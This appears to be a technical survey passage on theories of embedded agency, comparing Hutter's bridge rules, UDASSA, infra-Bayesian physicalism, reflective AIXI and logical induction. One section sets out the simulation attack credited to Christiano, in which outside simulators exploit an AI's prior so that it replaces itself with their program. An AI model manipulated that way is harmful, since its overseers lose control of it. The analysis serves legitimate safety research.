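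Hutter therefore judges a theory by two programs together. Program $q$ generates a world, and program $s$ extracts one observer's experience from that world. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, the best one minimizes

$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s)$$

This explains why it was reasonable to stop treating the Earth as the centre of the universe. A Sun-centred model has a shorter $q$ but a longer $s$, because $s$ has to convert the planets' positions into what astronomers on a moving Earth see. The Sun-centred model is preferred if it shortens $q$ by more bits than it lengthens $s$. It is also more accurate, so it needs fewer bits for a list of corrections.

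By Hutter's estimates, locating an observer in a huge world takes far fewer bits than describing the world's physics. It takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among eight planets, and 33 for one person among 7 billion, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that, which is still 16,000 bits.

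These 111 bits cover only the observer's position. The program $s$ also has to describe how the observer perceives things, and Hutter does not estimate the length of that part. Kosoy and Appel think a full bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics.

Hutter also gives a reason for preferring short programs. Suppose that every program of up to $L$ bits is equally likely to have generated our world. A program of $l$ bits still works with unread bits added at the end, and there are about $2^{L-l}$ ways to add them. A program that is 10 bits shorter than its rival therefore accounts for about a thousand times as many candidates. The proof covers an observer who sees the whole world. For ordinary observers, Hutter assumes that chance selects $s$ in the same way.

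### Weighting observers by the programs that find them

Hutter's rule selects one pair of programs, but Wei Dai had earlier suggested using all of them. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) summed up this theory, now called UDASSA, as the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. The universal distribution is a universal prior over patterns of information. Under the self-selection assumption, an observer should treat its present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, weighted by this prior.

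*Summary of UDASSA* suggests that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a world and one that selects the observer within it. If the parts take 500 and 200 bits, the observer's experience has a weight of about $2^{-700}$. A second exact copy that is equally easy to find doubles the total weight of that experience to about $2^{-699}$.

The theory can handle an infinite world, where an agent may have infinitely many copies that cannot all have equal probability. For a copy that lives $10^{60}$ steps after some natural starting point, specifying the time alone typically takes about 200 bits. Later copies take more, and the weights of all the copies add up to a finite number.

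It also has some odd consequences:

- **Landmarks.** If a copy lives near something easy to describe, and this saves 10 bits, it counts about a thousand times as much as an identical copy elsewhere.
- **Thick computers.** Suppose a computer two atoms thick runs a simulation of a person, and either layer could run it alone. There are two equally short ways to find the simulation, one for each layer, so it counts twice as much as the same simulation on a computer one atom thick. If the weight also measures how much the person's life matters, removing one layer is as bad as shutting down the computer on a coin toss.
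- **No link between moments.** Suppose a machine copies a person and later copies the copy, so that there are three people. The theory weights all three, but it does not tell the person beforehand whether to expect to remain the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3.

A supporter could reply to the second point that the program may follow the computer as one object instead of listing atoms, so thickness hardly matters. But then the weights depend on how people choose to describe things, and the theory already has a similar problem. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* points out that different universal machines give different weights, and that nothing in the theory of computation makes one machine the right one. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai gave up the theory in favour of updateless decision theory.

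Leuenberger's version of space-time embedded intelligence offers one possible link between moments. In it, a mind-state $a$ should give another mind-state $b$ a weight of roughly $2^{-K(b \mid a)}$, where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns $a$ into $b$. If travelling by teleporter added 3 bits to the program that turns today's mind-state into tomorrow's, tomorrow would count about an eighth as much as it would without the teleporter. Survival is then a matter of degree, and the same formula applies to other people's minds.

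Leuenberger also applies these ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom argued that if simulated people far outnumber real ones, we are almost certainly simulated. Leuenberger weights each group by how easy its members are to extract from the world:

$$P(\text{simulated}) \approx \frac{N_S f_S}{N_S f_S + N_R f_R}$$

$N_S$ and $N_R$ are the numbers of simulated and real mind-states, and $f_S$ and $f_R$ are the average weights of the programs that extract them. With 1,000 simulated mind-states for every real one, Bostrom's reasoning gives a 99.9 percent probability of being simulated. If the simulated mind-states take 10 more bits to extract than the real ones, the probability is about 49 percent. If they take 20 more bits, it is about 0.1 percent.

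Leuenberger concludes that people could avoid moral obligations to artificial minds by building them in a form that is extremely hard to extract. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the formula, since whether a mind suffers does not seem to depend on how hard it is to extract.

### Slow learning, a towel and the agent's own origins

Kosoy and Appel object to counting bridge rules towards a hypothesis's complexity at all. A Cartesian agent uses a prior that favours simple hypotheses because the laws of nature seem simple, but the hypothesis it has to learn also includes a bridge rule, so it is not simple. Describing an interface with a clump of dust in outer space takes about as many bits as describing an interface with a robot. The agent therefore starts out considering it about as likely that it is the dust as that it is the robot, and needs a lot of data to rule out all such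 possibilities.

One reply is that these possibilities cause only a limited number of errors. Suppose every hypothesis makes definite predictions and the agent follows the weighted majority. Each error then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of $2^{-700}$, the agent makes at most 700 errors, and the bridge rule accounts for only 200 of them.

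This bound applies to an agent that predicts and then sees the right answer. Kosoy and Appel point out that an agent that learns by acting can need far more time. If it must guess a password of $n$ binary digits and gets a reward only for the whole password, the number of attempts it needs grows like $2^n$. Even in simpler problems, the known bounds for Thompson sampling grow with the square of the agent's initial uncertainty. Practical programs also need more computing power to test more hypotheses.

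Their second objection concerns events that are simple to describe in percepts but complicated to describe in physics. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the robot's camera and every pixel turns black. The hypothesis "ordinary physics applies until every pixel is black, and then the constants of nature change" is only slightly longer than "ordinary physics applies", because "every pixel is black" is a short phrase in the language of percepts. If the exception takes 15 bits, the agent gives the longer hypothesis about 1/33,000 of the weight of ordinary physics. A physicist would have to describe this camera in terms of particles to state the same exception. If that took 150 bits, the longer hypothesis would have practically no weight.

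The agent needs only one towel to refute this particular exception, so the objection is strongest for events that the agent has never experienced, especially if it must act before it sees what follows.

The third objection is that a Cartesian agent cannot treat its own existence as evidence. The theory of evolution explains why people exist, which counts in its favour, and people also use it to predict that heavy antibiotic use will produce resistant bacteria. AIXI's hypotheses are all about what the agent will perceive, so they all assume that it exists. AIXI could still learn about evolution from fossils and bacteria, because these affect its percepts. It misses only the additional evidence from the existence of something like itself.

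### A simulation with a shorter bridge rule

Bridge rules create a more serious problem if other agents can exploit them. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy credits Paul Christiano with the basic argument. In it, the inhabitants of a world with simple laws want to influence ours. They work out that people here are building a powerful AI and simulate what it will see. They write the results somewhere that is very easy to describe in their own physics, such as the spins of certain electrons. The AI then has two hypotheses that fit all its observations.

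| Hypothesis | Laws and starting state | Bridge rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is in our world | 500 bits | 200 bits | 700 bits |
| The AI is in the simulation | 600 bits | 50 bits | 650 bits |

The simulating world has more complicated physics, but its inhabitants have made the bridge rule shorter. The hypothesis describing that world is 50 bits shorter in total, so a Cartesian agent gives it $2^{50}$ (about a million billion) times the weight. In Kosoy's own example, the attackers save 100 bits and gain a factor of $2^{100}$.

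The AI is now practically certain that it is in the simulation, so the attackers control what it expects to happen next. They could, for example, make it expect a disaster unless it replaces itself with a program of their choice. In our world the prediction is false, but by the time the AI finds out, it has already replaced itself.

The limit of 700 errors still holds, and a single false prediction eliminates the attackers' hypothesis. This is little help, because the attackers can predict everything correctly until one error is enough to achieve their aim. Filan adds that they may never have to risk an error. If the AI expects something terrible to happen whenever it departs from a certain policy, it will never depart and so never learn that the threat was empty.

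The argument requires that another world has inhabitants who can predict our AI in detail and want to influence it, and nobody can estimate how likely that is. But the AI doesn't need evidence that such beings exist, because its prior includes every computable world and the attackers only need a short enough description.

Physicalist hypotheses have no bridge rules, so the comparison is between 500 bits for our world and 600 bits for the simulating one, which gives our world $2^{100}$ times the weight. But if the simulating world's laws took only 450 bits, its hypothesis would still have $2^{50}$ times the weight of ours. Kosoy and Appel accept that such attacks remain possible, but they expect that the false hypotheses won't be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. An agent could then protect itself by requiring its leading hypotheses to agree before it acts.

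Kosoy also conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same world will come to agree if they share their evidence. A Cartesian AI and its user may see the same events yet disagree about whether they are in a simulation, because each has a prior centred on its own percepts. A physicalist prior is not centred on any agent's percepts, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

### How a physicalist agent finds itself

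A physicalist agent works out which inputs the world runs its program on, rather than using a bridge rule. These are the inputs for which a different output would make the world look different. In the two-robot example, the world runs the program on both "red room" and "green room". The agent chooses one action for each input, and each robot takes the action for the input it receives, so the agent does not have to decide which robot it is.

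A selfish physicalist agent can ignore a world that contains no copies of itself, because nothing it decides affects how good that world is. Hutter's string of binary numbers appears to be such a world, although neither Hutter nor Kosoy and Appel make the comparison. The string contains a record of everything the agent might do, but it would be the same whatever the agent's program returned, so it does not run the program. Hutter rejects the string because locating anyone in it takes too many bits, whereas a physicalist agent would conclude that nobody is there.

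An agent's existence can also count as evidence in this way. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and the agent's probability of existing is at least 0.9 under the first and at least 0.001 under the second. If the agent does not exist, the loss is the worst possible, whatever its policy. Suppose one policy lowers the loss by 0.3 if the agent exists under the first hypothesis, and another does the same under the second. The first policy gains $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ and the second gains $0.001 \times 0.3 = 0.0003$. The hypothesis that better explains the agent's existence therefore has 900 times as much influence on its choice.

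Hypotheses with too many copies also lose influence. Hutter discusses a multiverse that runs every program. It would run the agent on every possible input, so the agent would have every possible experience whatever it decided. Since a selfish agent's loss depends on its best-off copy, its choices would usually make little difference. Kosoy and Appel note exceptions, such as an agent that cares only about its own actions, not its observations.

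In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the number of copies with the same history does not matter. Kosoy explained why to Filan with a series of cases. Two servers that run the same AI seem to be two copies, whether they are in separate rooms or side by side. The count is less clear for a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against random errors, or for one that simply has thicker wires. There is no clear point at which two copies become one, so Kosoy concludes that the number is not well defined. UDASSA gives the computer with thicker wires more weight, while in Kosoy and Appel's theory it matters only whether the world runs the program on a given input.

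This is a drawback when the agent has to bet without seeing its surroundings. Suppose a thousand copies are in red rooms and one is in a green room, and each has to bet on the colour of its room. Someone who counts copies would bet on red. A selfish agent in Kosoy and Appel's original theory is indifferent, because at least one copy wins whichever colour it chooses, and the best-off copy determines the loss. This result follows from their definitions, although they do not discuss such a bet. Ogren's version permits other rules for combining different histories, but it still does not count identical copies.

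A Cartesian agent might discover physicalism as a hypothesis about its percepts. The hypothesis would have to contain the agent's own program, because it works by finding where the world runs that program. AIXI cannot have such a hypothesis, since no finite program computes what AIXI does. Kosoy thinks that an agent with access to a sufficiently powerful computer might form one, if a short program on that computer could reproduce the agent's behaviour. The agent would still have to overcome a prior that favours other hypotheses. Conversely, Kosoy and Appel found that a physicalist agent needs many bits to describe a world in which it really is separate from its environment.

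### When copies multiply unevenly

Copies cause a different problem for agents that learn from frequencies. Kosoy considered a population of robots that all run the same learning program, in a world that can copy them along with their memories. In one example, a robot in state A moves to state B, and a robot in state B becomes two robots, one in each state. The population starts with a single robot in A, which moves to B and then splits. The table shows how many robots remember that they were in B immediately after this first split.

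| Step | Number of robots | Share that remember B after the first split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 8 | 5/8 |

The split happened only once, but its apparent probability keeps changing because robots in B multiply sooner than robots in A. No single probability distribution over histories can match the whole population at both step 2 and step 3. In this example the shares settle at about 0.62, so a robot could still learn a fixed rule that works well in the long run.

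When the robots' actions affect the copying, there may be no such rule. Suppose a coin toss puts each robot in a red or a green room with equal probability. The robots can then press a red button that duplicates everyone in a red room, or a green button that duplicates everyone in a green room. If they always press the red button, two thirds of the robots remember red after each toss, but if they always press the green button, only one third do. The apparent probability of red therefore depends on what the robots do after the toss.

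From a robot's point of view, the world behaves as if it had predicted the robot's choice, as in Newcomb's problem. AIXI's environments cannot represent this because they predict each percept from the history and the current action, not from later actions.

Kosoy proposed an infra-Bayesian hypothesis for such worlds. In it, an imaginary adversary picks a time and guesses the robots' policy up to that time. It simulates the whole population, selects one robot at random, and shows the agent that robot's observations in order. If the agent's behavior contradicts the guess, the hypothesis assigns it the maximum reward from then on. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, so it can ignore wrong guesses and choose the policy that does best when the guess is right. Kosoy expected that robots using this hypothesis would eventually do about as well on average as any policy allows, but had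 not checked this.

The same reasoning should work for any fixed way of weighting the copies. Kosoy compared the weightings to frames of reference in physics, since the same learning program can be rational in all of them. This avoids choosing between UDASSA's weights and equal weights for beliefs, but it does not settle what the robots should care about, because the best policy for the average robot may depend on the weighting. The proposal keeps actions and observations separate, so it belongs to the Cartesian form of infra-Bayesianism. Its average depends on the number of robots, a number that the physicalist theory considers meaningless.

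### One stream of experience, a window, or no place at all

Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents treat a twin's behaviour as evidence about their own, but they do not consider which twin they are. Each of their hypotheses describes a single history, which the agent takes to be its own. If a machine copied such an agent and put one copy in a red room and two in green rooms, the hypotheses would have to represent three simultaneous experiences as one uncertain percept. The theory does not determine whether the probability of red should be 1/3, 1/2 or something else. If the copying happened repeatedly, most copies would see green about two thirds of the time and learn to expect it, but a copy that saw only red rooms would learn to expect red.

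Bridge rules also add complexity to these agents' hypotheses, though perhaps less than to AIXI's. AIXI needs a world that accepts actions from outside, so its hypothesis must specify how each action overrides what the robot's circuits would otherwise do. In a hypothesis about a universe, physics can produce the robot's behaviour, and the bridge rules can then read off both actions and percepts. This comparison does not appear in any source. Simpler bridge rules would not remove the simulation problem, because attackers could still make the readings easier to find.

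In space-time embedded intelligence, the utility function determines what counts as the agent. Suppose, in the Game of Life example, that a program can keep its heart in its original block and protect it there, in which case the heart survives with probability 0.7. The program can instead build a second heart elsewhere, but this leaves fewer resources for defence, so each heart survives independently with probability 0.5.

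| Utility | One heart | Two hearts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the original heart survives | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 if at least one heart survives | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Half the number of surviving hearts | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The best program copies itself under the second and third utility functions but not under the first. Orseau and Ring's equation does not determine which utility function is right. It also needs no bridge rule for the program's percepts, since the utility function applies directly to the bits in its window. But someone has to decide where the window is, and if it follows the agent around the world, the rule for moving it serves much the same purpose as a bridge rule. A designer whose $\rho$ gives some probability to being in a simulation would rank programs by how they do both inside and outside one.

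Logical induction has no notion of place. In the world with two robots, a logical inductor that knows the laws and the starting state would assign probabilities approaching 1 to "robot 1 will see red" and "robot 2 will see green". To express "I will see red", somebody has to add a symbol for the reasoner's own next observation, and the theorems about the world do not connect that symbol to either robot. A designer could add a bridge rule connecting them as another axiom, but then the reasoner would take its location as given. Without that axiom, the reasoner could learn its location only from a long series of such observations, which again assumes a single stream of experience.

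## Whether any of these theories is the limit that embedded agents approach

The theories disagree about successors, memories and copies, but capable agents might still grow more alike as they gain computing power. Someone who calls one of these theories the limit of that process could mean any of four things:

- Convergence: agents come closer to the ideal as their computing power grows.
- Dominance: the ideal agent does at least as well as every rival.
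- Stability: an agent that fits the ideal and examines its own design would keep it.
- Uniqueness: the definition describes one agent, not many.

An ideal can have some of these properties without the others. For example, "Always take the first option on the list" is a single rule that any computer can follow exactly, but it performs badly. Embedded agents can approach a single ideal only if the theory has at least convergence and uniqueness.

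### Getting closer with more computing

Most of the theories allow some kind of convergence. Leike and Hutter showed that an ordinary computer can approximate a version of AIXI that accepts slightly suboptimal actions. An ordinary computer can also approximate reflective AIXI with at least one of the possible oracles. A logical inductor's prices can be computed each day and converge to limits. Kosoy and Appel expect that a physicalist agent could read its own code and search for a policy within any chosen margin of the best.

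In space-time embedded intelligence, the best program is already an ordinary program, and the difficulty is finding it. No source discusses whether a growing computer could do so. But there are only finitely many programs of at most $l$ bits, so if a computer can approximate the value of each one, its estimates will eventually rank the best one first, unless two are tied for best.

A policy can score close to the ideal without resembling it much. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that a computable policy can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's early actions in a table. If each cycle counts nine tenths as much as the one before, everything after cycle 66 carries less than a thousandth of the total weight, so a table of AIXI's first 66 actions scores within 0.001 of AIXI. With two possible percepts per cycle, the table has about $7 \times 10^{19}$ entries.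 The policy has no method of learning, and its actions after cycle 66 can be anything.

These approximation results also keep the problem fixed while computing power grows. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that this never happens for an embedded agent, because its world always has more capacity than it does, however large it becomes. In ordinary machine learning, a designer can enlarge an agent until it has more capacity than a given environment, and AIXI and its environments are both unlimited. But an agent simulated within an unlimited world occupies a finite region, and the size of that region limits the agent's memory and computing.

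For example, suppose an agent has to predict the flashes of a lamp that flashes once every million steps, with no other clock. It needs a million distinct internal states, which takes 20 bits of memory. An agent with 10 bits can count only to 1,024. More memory solves the problem for this lamp, but the world can always contain one that flashes less often.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that such an agent should never stop learning. They tested this with an algorithm that rewards interactivity, their measure of continual adaptation. Deep nonlinear neural networks had trouble sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as their capacity grew. The conclusion depends on making interactivity the goal, because an agent that only has to switch on a heater below 18 degrees can stop learning. But whatever its goal, a growing agent in an unlimited world can never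 hold every hypothesis about that world, as AIXI can. It could still become the best agent of its size, which is closer to Russell's standard of bounded optimality and gives a different ideal for each size.

### Doing at least as well as every rival

AIXI has the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but only if the measure and the agent use the same universal prior. Reflective AIXI is likewise optimal when judged by its own prior. A stronger claim would require comparing agents in each world separately.

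Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that every policy has this property, even one that does nothing. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, the two must take different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the first policy's action and 0 forever to any other agent. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well as the first in every environment.

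Asymptotic optimality comes in a strong and a weak version. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no agent can meet the strong version, in which the gap to the best possible value vanishes in every computable environment. The weak version requires only that the average gap vanish. AIXI does not meet it, because it may stop exploring too early. A known uncomputable agent meets it for some ways of discounting the future, but that agent has to explore even when it thinks exploring will probably be disastrous.

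The punishing worlds that Orseau and Ring describe are another obstacle. In such a world, reward depends on the agent's code. One particular program always gets 0 and every other program always gets 1, so for every agent there is a world in which all other agents do better. In AIXI's environments, two agents that always act alike have the same expected reward, but in a punishing world an agent can do worse than a copy of itself with one unused instruction added.

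This result does not undermine Orseau and Ring's equation for the best initial program, because the equation averages over worlds instead of requiring success in all of them. They do not calculate how much the punishing worlds affect that average, but a rough estimate is possible if the prior favours short programs. If a program has no description shorter than 1,000 bits, a world that singles it out also takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so that world barely affects the average. A world that punishes a broad class of agents, such as all those that plan ahead, could have a much shorter description and so more weight.

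One could also exclude such worlds as unfair. Yudkowsky proposed that a decision problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's decisions, not on how it makes them. But this rule would also exclude Soares's thermometer game, in which heat from the agent's computing destroys the prizes, even though real computers give off heat.

### A measure of intelligence with no maximum

Kosoy and Appel's measure of intelligence compares policies for one program instead of comparing programs. With logarithms to base 2, it is

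$$g(G) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \beta}\big[\, L_{\text{pol}}(G, \pi) \le L_{\text{pol}}(G, G^*) \,\big]$$

$G$ is the agent's program, and $G^*$ is the policy that the program carries out. $L_{\text{pol}}(G, \pi)$ is the worst expected loss if the program follows policy $\pi$. The baseline $\beta$ is a probability distribution over policies that favours simple ones. If a policy drawn from the baseline has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well as $G^*$, the agent has 10 bits of intelligence.

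A world that punishes $G$ whatever it does adds the same loss to every policy, so it does not change how this score ranks them. Kosoy and Appel do not mention this case.

A "physicalist AIXI" would need an infinite score on this measure, meaning that a policy drawn from the baseline would have zero probability of doing as well as the agent. No program can achieve this, because the baseline could draw the program's own policy, which would do equally well. If the baseline gives that policy a probability of $2^{-1000}$, the score is at most 1,000.

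An uncomputable agent like AIXI has no source code, so the measure does not apply to it. Kosoy and Appel considered allowing agents with a separate program for each size of problem. Such an agent would have to follow the best policy for an agent with exactly its code. But changing the code to follow a better policy creates a new agent, for which a different policy may be best. They saw no obvious proof that this process has a fixed point.

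They do expect that agents can reach any finite score once the theory covers unlimited lifetimes. An agent could search for a policy within a margin $\epsilon$ of the best, and a smaller $\epsilon$ would give a higher score. If they are right, physicalist agents can always improve but have no best agent to approach. AIXI, by contrast, is uncomputable but has a definition that programs can aim at.

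### Keeping one's own design

AIXI's formula assumes that the same rule will choose every later action, so AIXI cannot evaluate whether to keep its design. An agent that uses Orseau and Ring's equation can. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the equation expresses the goal of a self-improving machine choosing its next version as well as the goal of human programmers. But the equation does not favour programs that preserve themselves, so if the best plan is to build something entirely different, the program that builds it ranks first. The ideal is therefore the best program to start with, but it may be replaced after the first step.

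Reflective AIXI and the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues have a more limited kind of stability. Their hypotheses include their own policies, so they can learn the truth about themselves without adding hypotheses. This does not show that they would keep their design, because their definitions leave out self-modification. Logical inductors are similarly limited, because they learn to trust only their own later prices.

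The stability of selfish physicalist agents could prevent convergence. Such an agent refuses to turn into a better program, so one with a mediocre program would keep it, although Kosoy and Appel do not draw this conclusion. The agent could learn about the world, but it would not rebuild itself to reason better.

### Many versions of each ideal

Solomonoff's predictor depends only mildly on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, so it also changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions for a computable sequence by at most a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may never learn about the actions it does not take.

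*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows how serious this is by constructing a "dogmatic" prior. One starts with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$. A new environment $\nu$ behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. The new prior combines the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

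This is still a universal prior, since every environment keeps some weight. $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions while the agent follows $\pi$, so observations don't change their relative weights. After rescaling, $\nu$ has weight $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $\xi$ has weight $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. If the agent deviates, it gets no reward under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so deviating is worth at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$.

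With $\epsilon = 0.01$, AIXI expects a reward of less than 0.01 from deviating, so it follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If the task is to predict random-looking bits and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns a third of the available reward, while an agent that tosses a coin earns half. The same method can also be used to choose a universal prior under which doing nothing scores almost as high as possible on Legg and Hutter's measure.

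A second construction, for an agent with a fixed lifetime, removes AIXI's preferences. Every program on the new machine begins with a string of bits that specifies which of the agent's actions to reverse. All the strings have equal weight, so for every program that rewards going left, an equally likely one rewards going right. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

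These machines look unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require that it run programs written for a standard machine with only a few extra bits added. The dogmatic machine meets this requirement, since with $\epsilon = 1/1{,}024$ it needs only 10 extra bits. The requirement also depends on a choice of standard machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a natural choice by weighting machines according to how easily others simulate them, but no stable set of weights exists.

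The problem is smaller when mistakes are reversible. In worlds where an agent can always get back to any earlier situation, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead does become optimal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests another remedy, arguing that no prior is the correct one, so an operator should first override the agent's controls and make it try many actions. If this learning phase lasts long enough, different universal priors should lead to the same beliefs. This would refute the simple dogmatic environment, since the agent would deviate and survive. But the operator also has to survive the experiments, and the time needed depends on the prior. The learning phase also couldn't rule out a hypothesis in which deviations are punished only after the operator returns control to the agent.

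Reflective AIXI also depends on the choice of oracle, so its definition alone does not determine how well its agents do. In a game where two drivers each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, there are three Nash equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a coin. Each equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle, so two drivers with the same programs and beliefs earn 1 under some oracles and an average of 0.5 under another. This example is not in the original papers, but it follows from their theorem about equilibria.

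Many different sequences of prices also meet the criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues. All logical inductors for the same axioms eventually agree on sentences that the axioms prove or refute. But the criterion does not fix the price of a sentence that the axioms leave open, so one inductor might settle at 0.4 and another at 0.6.

Physicalist agents also depend on a prior, and Kosoy has noted that the theory can recommend more than one program even when the prior is fixed. The best policy depends on the agent's code, so several programs may each be right to act as they do. Kosoy thinks this may be useful. In some games, one of these programs does worse than a causal decision theory agent, while another might do as well as that agent.

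### Whether advanced minds would become physicalists

Kosoy conjectures that all sufficiently advanced minds converge on one type, and has called infra-Bayesian physicalism the best available guess at that type. Minds of one type could still have different goals and priors, so the conjecture is compatible with most of the results about multiple solutions. It is harder to explain why an agent that starts out as a Cartesian would become a physicalist.

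Kosoy and Appel showed how to translate a Cartesian hypothesis into a physicalist one. The complete sequence of actions and observations replaces the physical state, and the hypothesis leaves the agent's policy unspecified. They proved that every policy then has the same expected loss as in the Cartesian theory, provided that nothing simulates the agent on histories it does not live through. For selfish agents, the reverse translation is also possible, and it treats a physicalist as a Cartesian with an unusual prior over its percepts.

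Both translations have to include the agent's own program, so they are long for a capable agent. An agent's intelligence, measured against a universal prior, cannot exceed roughly the length of its shortest program. An agent with 10,000 bits of intelligence needs a program of about 10,000 bits or more, so it gives the other view a starting weight of about $2^{-10{,}000}$ or less. A capable Cartesian would need a great deal of evidence to accept physicalism, and a capable physicalist would need as much to accept that it is separate from its world.

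On this analysis, more intelligence makes conversion harder. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring the length of hypotheses relative to the agent's own program, so that mentioning the program adds no length. The two views would then start out roughly equal. Kosoy and Appel add that the penalty may be smaller for agents with limited computing power, because a short program can be capable, but that describing the state of the world might bring back a similar penalty. Without a change to how length is measured, the conjecture needs some other mechanism, such as designers choosing physicalist priors or the failure of agents that misjudge their place in the world.

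### What an ideal embedded agent should satisfy

Meulemans and colleagues make the best positive case that an ideal exists. They list informal requirements for a Bayesian theory of embedded intelligence and then show how to meet them. A theory has to specify a class of policies, a class of environments, a class of universes and a universal prior, such that:

- The classes contain every computable policy, environment and universe.
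- Any policy in the class, acting in any environment in the class, produces a universe in the class.
- The class of policies contains an agent that plans as an embedded Bayesian, using a universal mixture of those universes.

For worlds with several agents, they also require that fixing some agents' policies leaves the others with an environment still in the class. An agent can then treat a world full of similar agents as another environment in the class.

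Together, these requirements mean that the ideal agent fits inside the worlds it considers possible. Joint AIXI does not meet this condition. Reflective oracles satisfy all the requirements, and so does the reflective universal inductor, if one accepts agents that plan only approximately.

This shows that an agent can be as general as AIXI and still belong to the worlds it reasons about, which was in doubt for two decades. Two different constructions meet the requirements, and each allows many priors, so the result doesn't establish a single ideal. The requirements also don't guarantee good behaviour. For example, they allow a dogmatic prior.

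Meulemans and colleagues say that their list of requirements does not cover every aspect of embeddedness. It omits changes to an agent's policy, limits on computing, and the resources that thinking uses. It also includes no way for an agent to recognize a false memory or to tell which of several copies it is. A theory could therefore meet every requirement without resolving most of the cases on which the rival theories disagree.

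### Different questions and a possible combination

The theories look less like rivals when one compares the questions they answer.

| Theory | Question | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Space-time embedded intelligence | Which initial program is best? | A utility function and the probabilities $\rho$ |
| Reflective AIXI and embedded Bayesian agents | What should an agent with unlimited computing believe and do? | An oracle, a prior, and an intact memory and program |
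| Logical induction | How should beliefs improve as computing proceeds? | A source of true theorems |
| Bounded inductive rationality | How should an agent with limited computing make repeated choices? | Choices that it survives |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Which computations does the world run, and which policy is best? | A prior and a loss function |

Some of these answers could be combined. Orseau and Ring's equation needs a $\rho$, and a universal mixture over universes is a natural starting point for one. Neither the equation nor the mixture explains how a limited reasoner could work out what its hypotheses imply, which is the kind of question logical induction addresses. A designer could also use the equation to judge programs that use another theory to decide what to do.

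The theories' other answers conflict. Meulemans and colleagues' agents condition on their actions, while a physicalist agent compares policies, and the theories give different answers about improved successors and suspicious records. Anyone combining the theories has to choose between these answers. Some of the choices concern values, such as whether an improved successor's rewards count as the agent's own, and we cannot expect a theory of reasoning to settle them.

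The rest of the work is technical. A combined theory would need beliefs that cover both observations and computations, with useful bounds on how quickly they become accurate. It would need a way to judge untaken actions that doesn't let a mistaken belief permanently keep the agent from taking the actions that would correct it. The agent would have to plan using predictions of its own later actions, so that it can foresee the effects of rewriting itself. It would also have to account for the time, energy and side effects of its own thinking.

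Kosoy's later proposal about learning combines several of these elements, and Kosoy offers it as a candidate for the final standard an agent should meet. The agent's prior about the physical world stays fixed, and its experiments on a simulator make it better at working out which policy that prior favours. The standard requires the expected gap between the agent's loss and the best achievable loss to vanish as the computing time for these experiments grows. The gap must be small even assuming the agent exists, so an agent cannot meet the standard merely by being unlikely to exist.

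The agent also has to choose some experiments at random. Suppose it wants to know how often a plan succeeds in a million simulated cases and has time to test 1,000. If it picks the cases by a fixed rule, its beliefs may allow that the plan succeeds in exactly those cases. An agent that prepares for the worst would then learn nothing from the test. If it picks them at random, it can rule out such a coincidence with high probability.

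This is convergence in the sense that an agent gets closer to an ideal as it gets more computing power, but the ideal depends on the physical prior. Two agents with different priors could both meet the standard and act differently forever. Kosoy defends ignoring the experiments' side effects by appealing to Yudkowsky's idea of fairness, which is to judge an agent by its decisions and not by its thoughts.
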